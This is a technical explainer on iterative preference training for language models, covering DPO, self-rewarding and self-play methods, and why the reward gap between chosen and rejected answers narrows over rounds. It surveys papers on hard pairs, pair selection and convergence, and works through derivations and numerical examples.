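# What a narrowing reward gap between chosen and rejected samples means in iterative preference training

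## Iterative preference training and the margins it produces

Iterative preference training fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, most or all of them written by the model itself. In the usual version, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and a training step makes the best-scored answer more probable and the worst-scored answer less probable. The updated model then writes new answers and the cycle repeats, often for only a few rounds. Developers run these loops late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and has been through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers.

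The judge can be anything that can score or rank answers, such as a person, a program that runs unit tests, another language model, the model in training, or a reward model, which is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. The model in training is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are answers to a prompt. The winner of a comparison is called the chosen answer, and the loser is called the rejected answer. The reward gap is the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one.

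The reward gap can narrow a great deal over successive rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a ninefold fall. Several different processes can cause such a drop, and some are harmless. Telling them apart requires knowing which quantity was measured, because researchers use "margin" for at least three quantities that do not rise and fall together.

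### One round of training

Most of these loops use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a way to train a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. Their version samples two answers per prompt, has people label the better one, and trains the policy on the resulting pairs. Iterative DPO repeats these steps on new answers, whereas the original version goes through them only once.

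*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the best-known recipes for iterative preference training. The team first fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of good answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. They then trained it further in rounds that all followed the same steps.

1. A separate, fixed model writes new prompts in the style of the human-written ones.
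2. The policy samples N = 4 answers to each prompt, with enough randomness for the answers to differ.
3. The policy grades each answer out of 5, with points for things like relevance, clarity and expertise. Grades vary from one attempt to the next, so it grades every answer three times and the average counts.
4. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. If the two scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
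5. DPO trains the policy on the pairs, and the resulting model opens the next round.

The first round produced 3,964 preference pairs and the second 6,942. Both rounds improved the model, as judged by GPT-4. After one round, the model beat its starting point on 55.5% of test prompts and lost on 11.7%. After two rounds, it beat the one-round model on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%.

This kind of recipe doesn't specify where the answers come from or which model the update uses as its reference. On-policy sampling means drawing the training answers from the current policy rather than from an older model or a fixed dataset. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) classifies iterative DPO as on-policy for this reason. The label is not quite exact, because the policy changes with every gradient step while the answers are sampled at the start of the round.

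Throughout training, DPO compares the policy with a reference model, which is a frozen copy of some earlier model. Reference refresh means replacing that copy at each round with the policy from the round before. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, with a fixed external reward model as the judge. In both setups of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), the reference is whatever model the policy starts the round from, so it is refreshed when each round continues from the last one and stays fixed when each round restarts from the initial model. On-policy sampling and reference refresh often go together, but neither requires the other. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, give each its own adjustable parameter in their mathematical model of the loop and show that the long-run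 behaviour depends on both.

### Self-rewarding and self-play

In self-rewarding training, the method of Yuan and colleagues, the policy judges its own answers. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) present in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, has no judge. The chosen answer comes from a fixed set and is always treated as better than the rejected one, which the previous round's policy writes for the same prompt. That previous policy also serves as the reference. In theory the fixed answers are written by humans, but in the experiments they came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that OpenAI models had generated.

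In SPIN, the chosen answers stay fixed while the rejected answers come from the policy being trained, so any improvement in the policy narrows the gap. Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that training converges only when the policy's answers match the fixed distribution. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the same natural narrowing in a setup with fixed chosen answers and rejected answers from the current policy.

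In self-rewarding training, the policy generates both the chosen and the rejected answer, and both improve as it does. If every answer gains one point, the gap between the best and the worst stays the same, so improvement alone doesn't narrow it. The gap narrows only if the answers become closer in quality or the judge gets worse at ranking them.

### The DPO loss and its gradient

Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected answer, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference. DPO works with the quantity

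$$m = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

and minimises the average over all pairs of

$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

The log ratio $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and it measures how much more probable the policy makes the answer. The constant β, which Yuan and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. Rafailov and colleagues show that β times the log ratio behaves like a reward. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer one item to another is σ of the difference between the items' rewards, and solve for the reward that would make a given policy optimal. The solution is β times the log ratio plus a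 term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. β times the log ratio is therefore called the implicit reward, and $m$ is called the implicit margin.

Gradient descent changes the parameters according to

$$\nabla_\theta L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

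The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the weight. It is near 1 when the implicit reward ranks a pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, equals one half when $m = 0$, and shrinks towards 0 as the policy learns to separate the two answers correctly. The bracket is the direction term, which points towards parameters that make the chosen answer more probable and the rejected answer less probable. Wang, Wang and colleagues call these factors adaptive weighting and directional guidance. When Rafailov and colleagues left out the weight, the language model could degenerate.

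The judge's scores determine which answer is $y_w$ and which is $y_l$, but they don't appear in these formulas. A pair that scored 5 and 1 enters the loss in the same way as a pair that scored 4.3 and 4. A narrow reward gap therefore cannot directly weaken a standard DPO update. Any harm must come from the answers, which may be so similar that the direction term is small, or from the labels, which may be wrong.

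### Three quantities called the margin

The reward gap is the judge's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The judge scores both answers before training on the pair begins, so the pair's gap stays fixed for the whole round. It changes between rounds, when new answers replace the old ones.

The implicit margin $m$ depends on the policy, the reference and the two texts, and it changes with every gradient step. Training software commonly logs it under names such as "reward margin", which causes much of the confusion. Liu and colleagues use "preference margin" for the same expression without the factor β.

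The plain log-probability gap, $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, leaves out the reference model. Some losses use this gap directly. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues describe an older one, SLiC-HF, which penalises the policy until the gap exceeds a chosen threshold. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the policy's own log-probability as the reward in its theory, so the reward gap and the plain gap are the same by definition there, though not in general. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities (tokens are the word fragments in which a model writes), so a long answer tends to have a low log-probability regardless of its quality.

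The implicit margin is β times the change in the plain gap from reference to policy. If a round begins with a refreshed reference, the policy and reference are the same model, so both log ratios and the implicit margin are zero for every pair, however the judge rated the answers. The loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and the weight at one half. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the same starting point in a simplified, linear model of DPO, where each pair's weight in the parameter update decays as its margin grows.

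Refreshing the reference model puts the implicit margin near zero and the weight near one half at the start of every round. This includes the first round, when the quality gap is widest, and every round of the remedy that Wang, Wang and colleagues propose. In an appendix, they connect these values with the narrowing quality gap, but the values result from the refresh and give no information about the pairs.

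A made-up example shows how these quantities can change separately. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that at the start of a round the policy gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −210 and the rejected answer −190. The plain gap is −20 and the implicit margin is 0. After some training, both answers have a log-probability of −205. The plain gap is now 0, the implicit margin is 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2, and the weight has fallen to about 0.12. The judge scored the pair before training, so its reward gap, say 1.3, has not changed. At the start of the next round, the new policy becomes the reference, so the implicit margin returns to 0, and the judge scores a new set of pairs with an average gap of perhaps 0.9.

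When the reference is refreshed every round, the implicit margin rises within each round and returns to zero at the start of the next. The reward gap has one average value per round, and that average may fall throughout the run even though the implicit margin rises within every round. Without reference refresh, the policy has already moved away from the old reference by the time it writes the new answers, so a new pair can start with a positive or negative implicit margin.

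A rising implicit margin also does not prove that the policy is improving. In the example, the margin would also have reached 2 if the chosen answer had lost 10 units of log-probability and the rejected answer had lost 30. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports on 16 DPO configurations for agents that call software tools, and warns that a high margin can coexist with falling probability for correct answers. The sign of the chosen answer's own implicit reward was more informative than the margin for picking a checkpoint.

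The implicit margin and the reward gap differ in practice as well as in definition. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward with separately trained reward models at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. The two were about equally accurate on data like the training data, but the implicit reward was less accurate on data from other sources, by 3% on average and 7% at most. Iterative training also produces data unlike the original training data, since the answers change every round. When Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a small Gemma model, its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09% to 13.86% with a separate reward model and to 11.13% with the implicit reward.

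### What an outside judge measures

The reward gap has a weakness because the same judge that picks the pairs also measures the gap. In self-rewarding training, that judge also changes every round, so a one-point gap in round three may not mean what it meant in round one. The remedy is to measure the gap with an outside judge that stays fixed over all rounds and takes no part in choosing the training pairs. Wang, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the outside judge.

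We derived the gap that an outside judge should find from order statistics, the theory of ranked samples. The derivation is our own and does not come from any of the papers named above. It starts with N answers to one prompt, each scored by both the judge that picks pairs and the outside judge. We assume that the answers are independent draws and that the two scores jointly follow a normal distribution, at least roughly. The reward spread is the standard deviation of the outside judge's scores among these answers, and the judge agreement is the correlation between the two judges' scores.

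First, the picking judge takes its highest and lowest scorers. Measured in its own standard deviations, the expected distance between the largest and smallest of N normal draws is a constant, $c_N$. It is about 1.13 for N = 2, 2.06 for N = 4, 2.70 for N = 7 and 2.85 for N = 8. (Engineers know these constants from quality control, where tables list them as $d_2$.) Second, when an answer lies one standard deviation above average for the picking judge, the outside judge will on average place it above average by only the agreement times one standard deviation of its own. Put the two facts together:

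expected gap = $c_N$ × reward spread × judge agreement

With N = 7, a spread of 1 and an agreement of 0.6, the average gap in the outside judge's scores should be 2.70 × 1 × 0.6 = 1.62. If the picking judge's scores also have a spread of 1, their average gap for the same pairs will be 2.70. This gap is larger because each pair consists of the samples with the picking judge's highest and lowest scores, which include its errors, and the outside judge does not share all of those errors.

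The formula for the gap does not include the average score. Liu and colleagues found that the average reward in their three successive datasets rose from −6.57 to −5.28 and then to −4.31 (the first dataset held ready-made answers, and the later ones held the model's own). That rise is good evidence that the answers were improving, but it is not evidence about the gap between them. For a fixed N, only spread and agreement can change the gap. In the example, halving the spread reduces the gap measured by the outside judge to 0.81. Halving the agreement instead has the same effect, so the gap alone is not enough to determine which of the two changed.

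The assumption that scores are normally distributed is rough and sometimes false. On a five-point scale, good answers cluster near the top. Yuan and colleagues noticed that many of their grading examples scored 4, and they removed some examples with the most common score to reduce the skew. An automatic checker that returns only pass or fail gives either a gap of one or no pair. Dropping ties also raises the average gap. If each answer's score is the mean of three whole-number grades, every surviving pair has a gap of at least a third of a point, so some of the narrowing will show up as prompts that yield no pair. The formula also does not cover SPIN, which does not pair the highest- and lowest-scoring samples and where the gap does depend on the level of the policy's answers. The formula is best used as a guide to which way the gap should move and roughly how far.

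### The question

The reward gap can narrow over the rounds of iterative preference training for four main reasons, which involve changes in the policy, the pairs or the judge. A further question is whether anyone should try to widen the gap again.

- The pairs have become harder and more useful: the policy seldom writes a bad answer any more, so its rejected answers are near misses, and near misses teach distinctions that gross errors cannot.
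- The policy has converged: it already writes answers about as good as its judge or its fixed examples can lead it to, and a small gap means that training is nearly finished.
- Diversity and training signal are collapsing: the policy writes almost the same answer every time, so the best and the worst of its samples barely differ and the update has little to work with.
- The judge can no longer tell the answers apart: real differences in quality remain, but the scores have stopped tracking them, and the labels drift towards coin flips.

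## The view that closer pairs are more useful training examples

A policy learns little from a comparison it already gets right. Suppose a prompt asks for a function that averages a list of numbers. In the first round, the rejected answer may not run. Two rounds later, the rejected answer runs but crashes on an empty list. The judge's scores for the later pair are closer together, yet only that pair can teach the policy to handle empty lists. If the policy has stopped writing code that doesn't run, training has moved from gross errors to fine distinctions. Machine learning researchers call this progression from easy to hard a curriculum, and they call a rejected answer that is close to the chosen one but still worse a hard negative.

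The DPO gradient supports part of this argument, because easy pairs lose weight as training goes on. But with a refreshed reference, every pair starts the round with the same weight, as *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) also points out. Any advantage for close pairs must therefore come later in the round, when the weights of easy pairs have fallen and those of close pairs have not.

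*DynamicPO* (2026) reports a related effect in recommender systems, where a model learns to rank the item a user picked above several others. Under one variant of DPO, the model scored best (0.692) with five rejected items per chosen item, and the score fell to 0.665 with nineteen. According to the paper, the many easily separated items dilute the signal from the few that are hard to separate.

### Making rejected answers better on purpose

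Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, built a curriculum of this kind into their training loop. Because small models graded their own answers poorly, they dropped the judge and had the policy write both answers in each pair at a requested quality. They prompted it for a top-notch response that deserves 10 out of 10, which became the chosen answer, and for a good response that deserves a lower score, which became the rejected answer. The lower score was 3 in the first round, 5 in the second and 7 in the third (7 is the figure in the paper's results, but its description of the method gives 9). According to a separate reward model, requests for higher scores produced better answers on average.

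The team ran three rounds of training on Mistral-7B, which had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and one stage of preference training. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed GPT-4 model. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For comparison, they repeated the training with the requested score fixed at 3.

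| Requested score for the rejected answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 3 to 5 to 7 | 23.4% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Stays at 3 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 23.7% |

The policy kept improving only when its rejected answers also improved. After three rounds, the two versions differed by 2.2 percentage points, or 3.5 points in the raw win rate. With 805 prompts, the sampling error on a single win rate near 25% is about 1.5 points, so the result is encouraging but not decisive. On MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark scored out of 10, the two versions finished at 6.0 and 5.9.

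The separate reward model also scored the training pairs. Its average scores for chosen and rejected answers both rose over the rounds while the gap between them narrowed, as they should in a healthy curriculum. However, Xu and colleagues designed the gap to narrow, and the labels came from the instructions rather than a judge. In an ordinary loop, nobody plans the narrowing, and a judge has to decide which of two similar answers is better.

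NVIDIA also deliberately made some pairs harder when it trained Nemotron-4 340B, an open-weight model. Most of its synthetic pairs drew on answers from several intermediate models, but the harder ones used only answers from the best model available. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) credits these harder pairs with helping the model improve further, but does not isolate their effect.

### Selecting pairs by implicit margin

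Another way to get harder pairs is to select them from an existing dataset. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) computed the implicit margin of every pair using a preference-trained Llama 3 model and its earlier checkpoint. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins and trained a different 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The table gives that model's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

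| Dataset | Smallest-margin 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The small-margin pairs beat a random 10% on all four datasets, but only by about a point. When Qi and colleagues trained reward models instead of policies, the small-margin pairs again beat random ones on every dataset, but they beat the full dataset only on SHP. Selecting still harder pairs did not help. On SHP, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70.6% with the hardest 10% of pairs to 62.8% with the hardest 5%.

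Qi and colleagues justify their method with the gradient weight, which for correctly ordered pairs is largest when the margin is near zero. That argument applies to the model that computed the margins, but the model they then trained started with a margin of zero on every pair. Every pair therefore had the same weight at the start, so the weight can't explain why some pairs were better than others from the start. They also ranked pairs by signed margin, which puts pairs the selecting model orders wrongly at the top. Some of these will be hard, and others will be mislabeled.

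A small implicit margin also differs from a small reward gap. If a policy has failed to separate an excellent answer from a terrible one, the margin is small but the gap is wide. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed both quantities for the pairs in UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation. Some pairs with high implicit margins even had strongly negative reward gaps, meaning the external reward model preferred the rejected answer. The success of small-margin selection is therefore poor evidence that pairs with a narrow reward gap are useful.

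### Evidence that hard pairs do harm

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured difficulty almost the same way as Qi and colleagues but reached the opposite conclusion. They split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and computed its loss on each pair in the other, where a high loss means a low implicit margin. They repeated this with new splits and averaged the results.

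They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, with pairs ordered from easy to hard, and performance dropped when training reached the hard pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, discards the hard pairs. Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. The order of the remaining pairs made little difference.

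Wrong labels seem to explain only a small part of the harm from hard pairs. Correcting individual labels across the dataset with a separate reward model added 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than discarding the hard pairs did. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs and performance did not recover, but this is a weaker test, because flipping a whole block of labels helps only if more than half of them are wrong. They conclude that many hard pairs are correctly labelled but beyond the model's capacity. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Iterative training could run into this limit, since the pairs get harder while the model stays the same size.

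Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on separate sets of 2,000 pairs, chosen by reward gap or at random, and had GPT-4 judge the results. On UltraFeedback, the model won 91.2% of comparisons after training on the pairs with the widest gaps, 82.9% after training on random pairs and 73.3% after training on pairs with gaps near zero. Pairs with near-zero gaps also did worse than random ones on the other two datasets, by 4.5 points on summaries of Reddit posts and by 7.75 points on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. On the dialogues, however, the pairs with the widest gaps also did worse than random ones, by 2 points.

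They attribute this to noise in the judge's scores. A small error can reverse the label of a close pair, and training on reversed labels cancels out part of the effect of training on correct ones.

Deng and colleagues also ran iterative DPO, where the narrowing occurs. In each of three rounds, the standard version used pairs from 20,000 prompts, while theirs kept only the 5,000 pairs that scored highest on a combination of reward gap and implicit margin. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, selection changed the length-controlled win rate by −1.3 points in the first round, +0.7 in the second and +3.3 in the third, compared with the standard version. For the instruction-tuned version, the changes were +1.7, +3.9 and +4.0. The benefit of removing close pairs grew over the rounds, whereas it should have shrunk if those pairs became more valuable as the policy improved. The gains can't be attributed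 to the reward gap alone because selection used a combined score, but this is the most direct evidence against the view.

### The sweet spot

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, varied the gap more finely. They sampled 200 answers to each prompt, scored them with a reward model and picked seven: the highest, the lowest, the one nearest the mean, and those nearest one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven answers make 21 pairs, so they trained 21 policies from each of four starting models. The best pair was usually the answers two standard deviations above and below the mean. Training on this pair gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, against 45.2% for the usual method of pairing the best and worst of five samples. Pairing the answers one and two standard deviations above the mean gave only 34.6%.

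A follow-up with 400 samples per prompt clearly shows the effect of the rejected answer. In this table, the chosen answer is always the highest-scoring one.

| Position of the rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% |
| One above | 42.3% |
| At the mean | 48.2% |
| One below | 48.3% |
| Two below | 49.1% |
| Lowest of all 400 | 42.0% |

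The highest of 400 normally distributed scores lies about three standard deviations above the mean. Moving the rejected answer from two standard deviations below the mean up to the mean therefore shrinks the gap from about five standard deviations to three, and the win rate falls by less than a point. Closing the gap further lowers the win rate much more, although even the closest pairs left it above the 23.8% the model had before training.

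The poor result for the lowest of 400 shows that a gap can also be too wide. These pairs gave the lowest training loss, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to extremely bad answers. They recommend taking the chosen answer from all the samples and using the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. On average, the worst of five normal draws lies about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range where the table's results are flat.

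These positions are relative to each prompt's own distribution of scores. If all the policy's answers become closer in quality, there is still an answer two standard deviations below the mean, but the absolute gap between it and the others is smaller. A developer can use the sweet spot to choose which of the available answers to reject, but not to judge whether training still works once the standard deviation has shrunk.

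### How far the results fit together

Unreliable labels explain part of the disagreement. In a dataset scored by a judge, close pairs are the most likely to be mislabeled, so filtering them out also removes many errors. Xu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by requesting answers of different quality, and they found that closer pairs helped. Their result is compatible with that of Deng and colleagues if close pairs are useful when labeled correctly and harmful when mislabeled. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that wrong labels are not the full explanation, because hard pairs did harm even after a reward model had corrected many of the labels.

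How close the pairs are also matters. Xiao and colleagues found that win rates barely changed over a wide range of gaps and fell steeply only when both answers came from the top of the distribution. A moderate narrowing could therefore be harmless, or even useful, in a loop where a severe one would be damaging.

When close pairs hurt training, the loss function may be at fault in some cases. Standard DPO ignores the size of the reward gap, so it pushes down a nearly perfect rejected answer as readily as a terrible one. NVIDIA saw its policy "unlearning" good rejected answers and switched to a loss that fits the implicit margin to the reward gap, so a close pair needs only a small margin. Over three rounds with this loss, the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, rose from 61.7% to 79.9%, though the training set also grew. *ξ-DPO* (2026) similarly recommends a milder margin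 for low-gap data with reliable rankings. When the margin was set too high, a Llama 3 model did much worse and began to repeat itself. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that pairs with small score differences slowed training and lowered win rates, but it also cites earlier work in which discarding difficult pairs hurt performance on truthfulness tasks.

The conflict between Qi and colleagues and Gao and colleagues is harder to explain, because both used implicit margins and trained models of about 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. Deng and colleagues' results also conflict with Qi and colleagues' rule, which would have put the pairs with the most negative implicit margins first. Training on the 2,000 such pairs from UltraFeedback gave a win rate of 37.0%, against 82.9% for random pairs. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the margins came from different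 kinds of model. Gao and colleagues trained theirs on part of UltraFeedback, as did Deng and colleagues, so a low margin marked a pair that contradicted the dataset's general pattern. Qi and colleagues used a model that was already aligned, and its low margins may have marked a different set of pairs. Testing this would require using both kinds of model to select pairs from the same data for the same policy.

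### Margin and connectivity in best-of-N data

The reward gap also grows with N, the number of samples per prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In their simplest case, the chosen answer is the best of N samples and the rejected answer is a separate random sample. With unlimited data, the learned reward for an answer $y$ is

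$$r(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{best}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant},$$

where $P_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the probability of drawing $y$ in a single sample and $P_{\text{best}}(y)$ is the probability that the best of N samples is $y$. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than $y$. If every individual answer is improbable, the ratio is close to $N F(y)^{N-1}$, and the learned rewards of two answers differ by about

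$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

For answers at the 90th and 50th percentiles, the difference is 0.59 when N is 2 and 8.8 when N is 16. Pukdee and colleagues call this difference the margin, but it is a property of the reward model, not the implicit margin or the reward gap. A larger margin makes the correct order of the two answers easier to learn, because a small estimation error is less likely to reverse it.

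A large N has a drawback, because the data then compare fewer kinds of answer with one another. The chosen answer is nearly always one of the best, so two middling answers are seldom compared. When the best of N is paired with the worst of a separate N, almost every comparison is between a top answer and a bottom one. Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity called connectivity, which is based on how much two candidate reward functions disagree. It is the lowest possible ratio of their disagreement on the training comparisons to their disagreement on the comparisons that matter in use. When connectivity is near zero, a reward function can fit the training data well and still be badly wrong elsewhere. As N grows, the margin increases linearly, while the bounds on connectivity contain terms that shrink exponentially.

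The best value of N depends on how many pairs are available. In a synthetic test, large values of N gave the best accuracy when pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. With real answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, larger N again helped when pairs were scarce, but with more pairs smaller N matched it and never beat it.

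This analysis partly supports the view that close pairs are useful, because comparisons between middling answers provide information that best-against-worst pairs lack. But in most iterative loops N stays fixed, and the gap narrows because the answers change. As a policy improves, more of its answers come from the top of the old range. Pukdee and colleagues imitated this shift by oversampling high-scoring answers, and the reward model became less accurate on all three datasets they tried, covering safety, mathematics and general instructions. Their explanation is that the margin between two answers depends on how many samples fall between them. They measured only reward models, so it is still unclear how the shift would affect a policy trained directly on the pairs.

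### What the view predicts

If the gap is narrowing because the pairs have become harder and more useful, label accuracy should stay high as the gap falls. An outside judge or automatic checker should still rate the chosen answer as better in most of the closest pairs. The policy's answers to prompts held out of training should also keep improving from round to round.

If this view is right, the outside judge's scores should rise faster for rejected answers than for chosen ones, because the policy has stopped making its worst mistakes. In the formula for the expected gap, the reward spread should shrink while judge agreement holds steady. The view would be weakened if the gap kept falling after held-out quality had levelled off, or if label accuracy fell towards 50%.

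## The view that the model has converged

If the reward gap keeps narrowing after held-out quality has levelled off, training may be nearly finished, and stopping would then be sensible.

SPIN is the best setting for testing this view because its chosen answers never change, which gives the policy a fixed target. Convergence then means exactly that the policy produces each possible answer as often as it appears in the dataset. When the policy writes both answers in a pair, it has no such target, and convergence can be much less desirable.

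### Self-play as a game

Chen, Deng and colleagues describe SPIN as a game between two copies of one model. The opponent is the policy from the previous round, $p_t$, which writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt. The main player is a scoring function $f$ that should score the dataset's answer $y$ above the opponent's. Training the main player means minimising the average of

$$\ell\big(f(x,y)-f(x,y')\big), \qquad \ell(t)=\log(1+e^{-t}).$$

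The opponent is then updated to a new policy $p$ that maximises the average of $f$ over its answers minus $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $p$ is from $p_t$. The solution is proportional to $p_t\,e^{f/\lambda}$.

If $f$ has the form $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_t)$, the opponent's best new policy is the same $p_\theta$ that appears inside $f$, so a single training run updates both players. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, and SPIN differs from DPO only in where its pairs come from.

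Two theorems describe where the game ends. Both assume that the network can represent the distributions involved. Theorem 5.2 shows that if the policy matches the data, staying put minimises the loss for every λ. If the policy does not match the data, some value of λ exists for which staying put is not optimal. Theorem 5.4 gives the exact result of a round that reaches the minimum of the loss:

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}.$$

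Answers that the policy writes too rarely gain probability, and answers that it writes too often lose it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The dataset gives the first one 80% of the time, the policy starts at 50%, and λ is 2. An outside judge scores the first answer 1 and the second 0, so the average reward gap is the first answer's share in the dataset minus its share in the policy's output.

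| | Probability of the first answer | Average reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After round 1 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| After round 2 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| After round 3 | 0.77 | 0.03 |

The gap falls tenfold in three rounds, but nothing has gone wrong. The policy still gives the second answer about a quarter of the time, close to its 20% share in the dataset.

λ matters more than it appears to from the theorems. Each exact round moves the policy's log-odds a fraction 1/λ of the way to the target. With λ = 2 the policy moves halfway, and with λ = 1 it reaches the target in one round. Below 1 it overshoots, and below ½ each overshoot is larger than the last, so the exact update converges only for λ above ½. Chen and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in all but their last round. In the example, an exact first round at that value would raise the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.999999.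 Real training avoids this because it makes only two passes over the data with a small learning rate, which stops it long before the exact minimum.

### The 2024 results

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B given supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and used 50,000 prompts from the same dataset. Over four rounds, the average score on the six benchmarks of the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 58.14 to 63.16. The gains in successive rounds were 2.66, 1.32, 0.85 and 0.19 points, and the researchers concluded that the model had reached a limiting point.

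Part of that pattern comes from the training schedule. The learning rate fell to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds, and the constant rose from 0.1 to 5.0 for the last one, so the policy would have moved less even if it had more left to learn. The drop from 2.66 to 1.32 is better evidence of saturation, because the learning rate and the constant were the same in both rounds and the later round used twice as many pairs.

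The policy had also not reached the limit of what a 7-billion-parameter model can do. When the team followed the fourth round with ordinary DPO on about 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, the average rose by another 0.89 points, and the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 54.9 to 60.1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits how much the policy can improve. Convergence in SPIN means that the policy has learned one dataset, and training on a better dataset can improve it further.

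### The objection that any policy becomes optimal

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*. When a generated answer is identical to the dataset's answer, the two log ratios in the loss cancel, and the loss equals log 2 for any policy. They conclude that once the chosen answer's advantage vanishes, any policy is optimal and training becomes unstable. If they are right, full convergence is dangerous because the loss no longer keeps the policy there.

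The argument is correct for identical samples but does not carry over to equal distributions, which is what convergence in SPIN means. Suppose the policy in the two-answer example has reached the target and gives the first answer exactly 80% of the time, as the dataset does. The dataset's answer and the policy's answer are the same in 68% of pairs. In 16% the first answer is chosen and the second rejected, and in another 16% the roles are reversed. Any change to the policy that gives a pair a margin of $m$ gives the reversed pair a margin of $-m$. Because $\ell$ is convex (its graph curves upwards), the average of $\ell(m)$ and $\ell(-m)$ is never below $\ell(0)$. With λ = 2, raising the first answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.92 would increase the average loss from 0.693 to 0.846, so the loss does penalise leaving the target. The proof of Theorem 5.2 uses the same convexity argument.

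The loss would be flat everywhere only if every prompt had a single fixed answer that the policy reproduced word for word. This hardly ever happens with open-ended questions but is much more common with spreadsheet formulas. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B model to turn plain-language requests into formulas, and 71% of the formulas the model generated for the first round of self-play exactly matched the reference. Pairs of identical samples have no effect on the update, so they waste computation but do not destabilise the policy.

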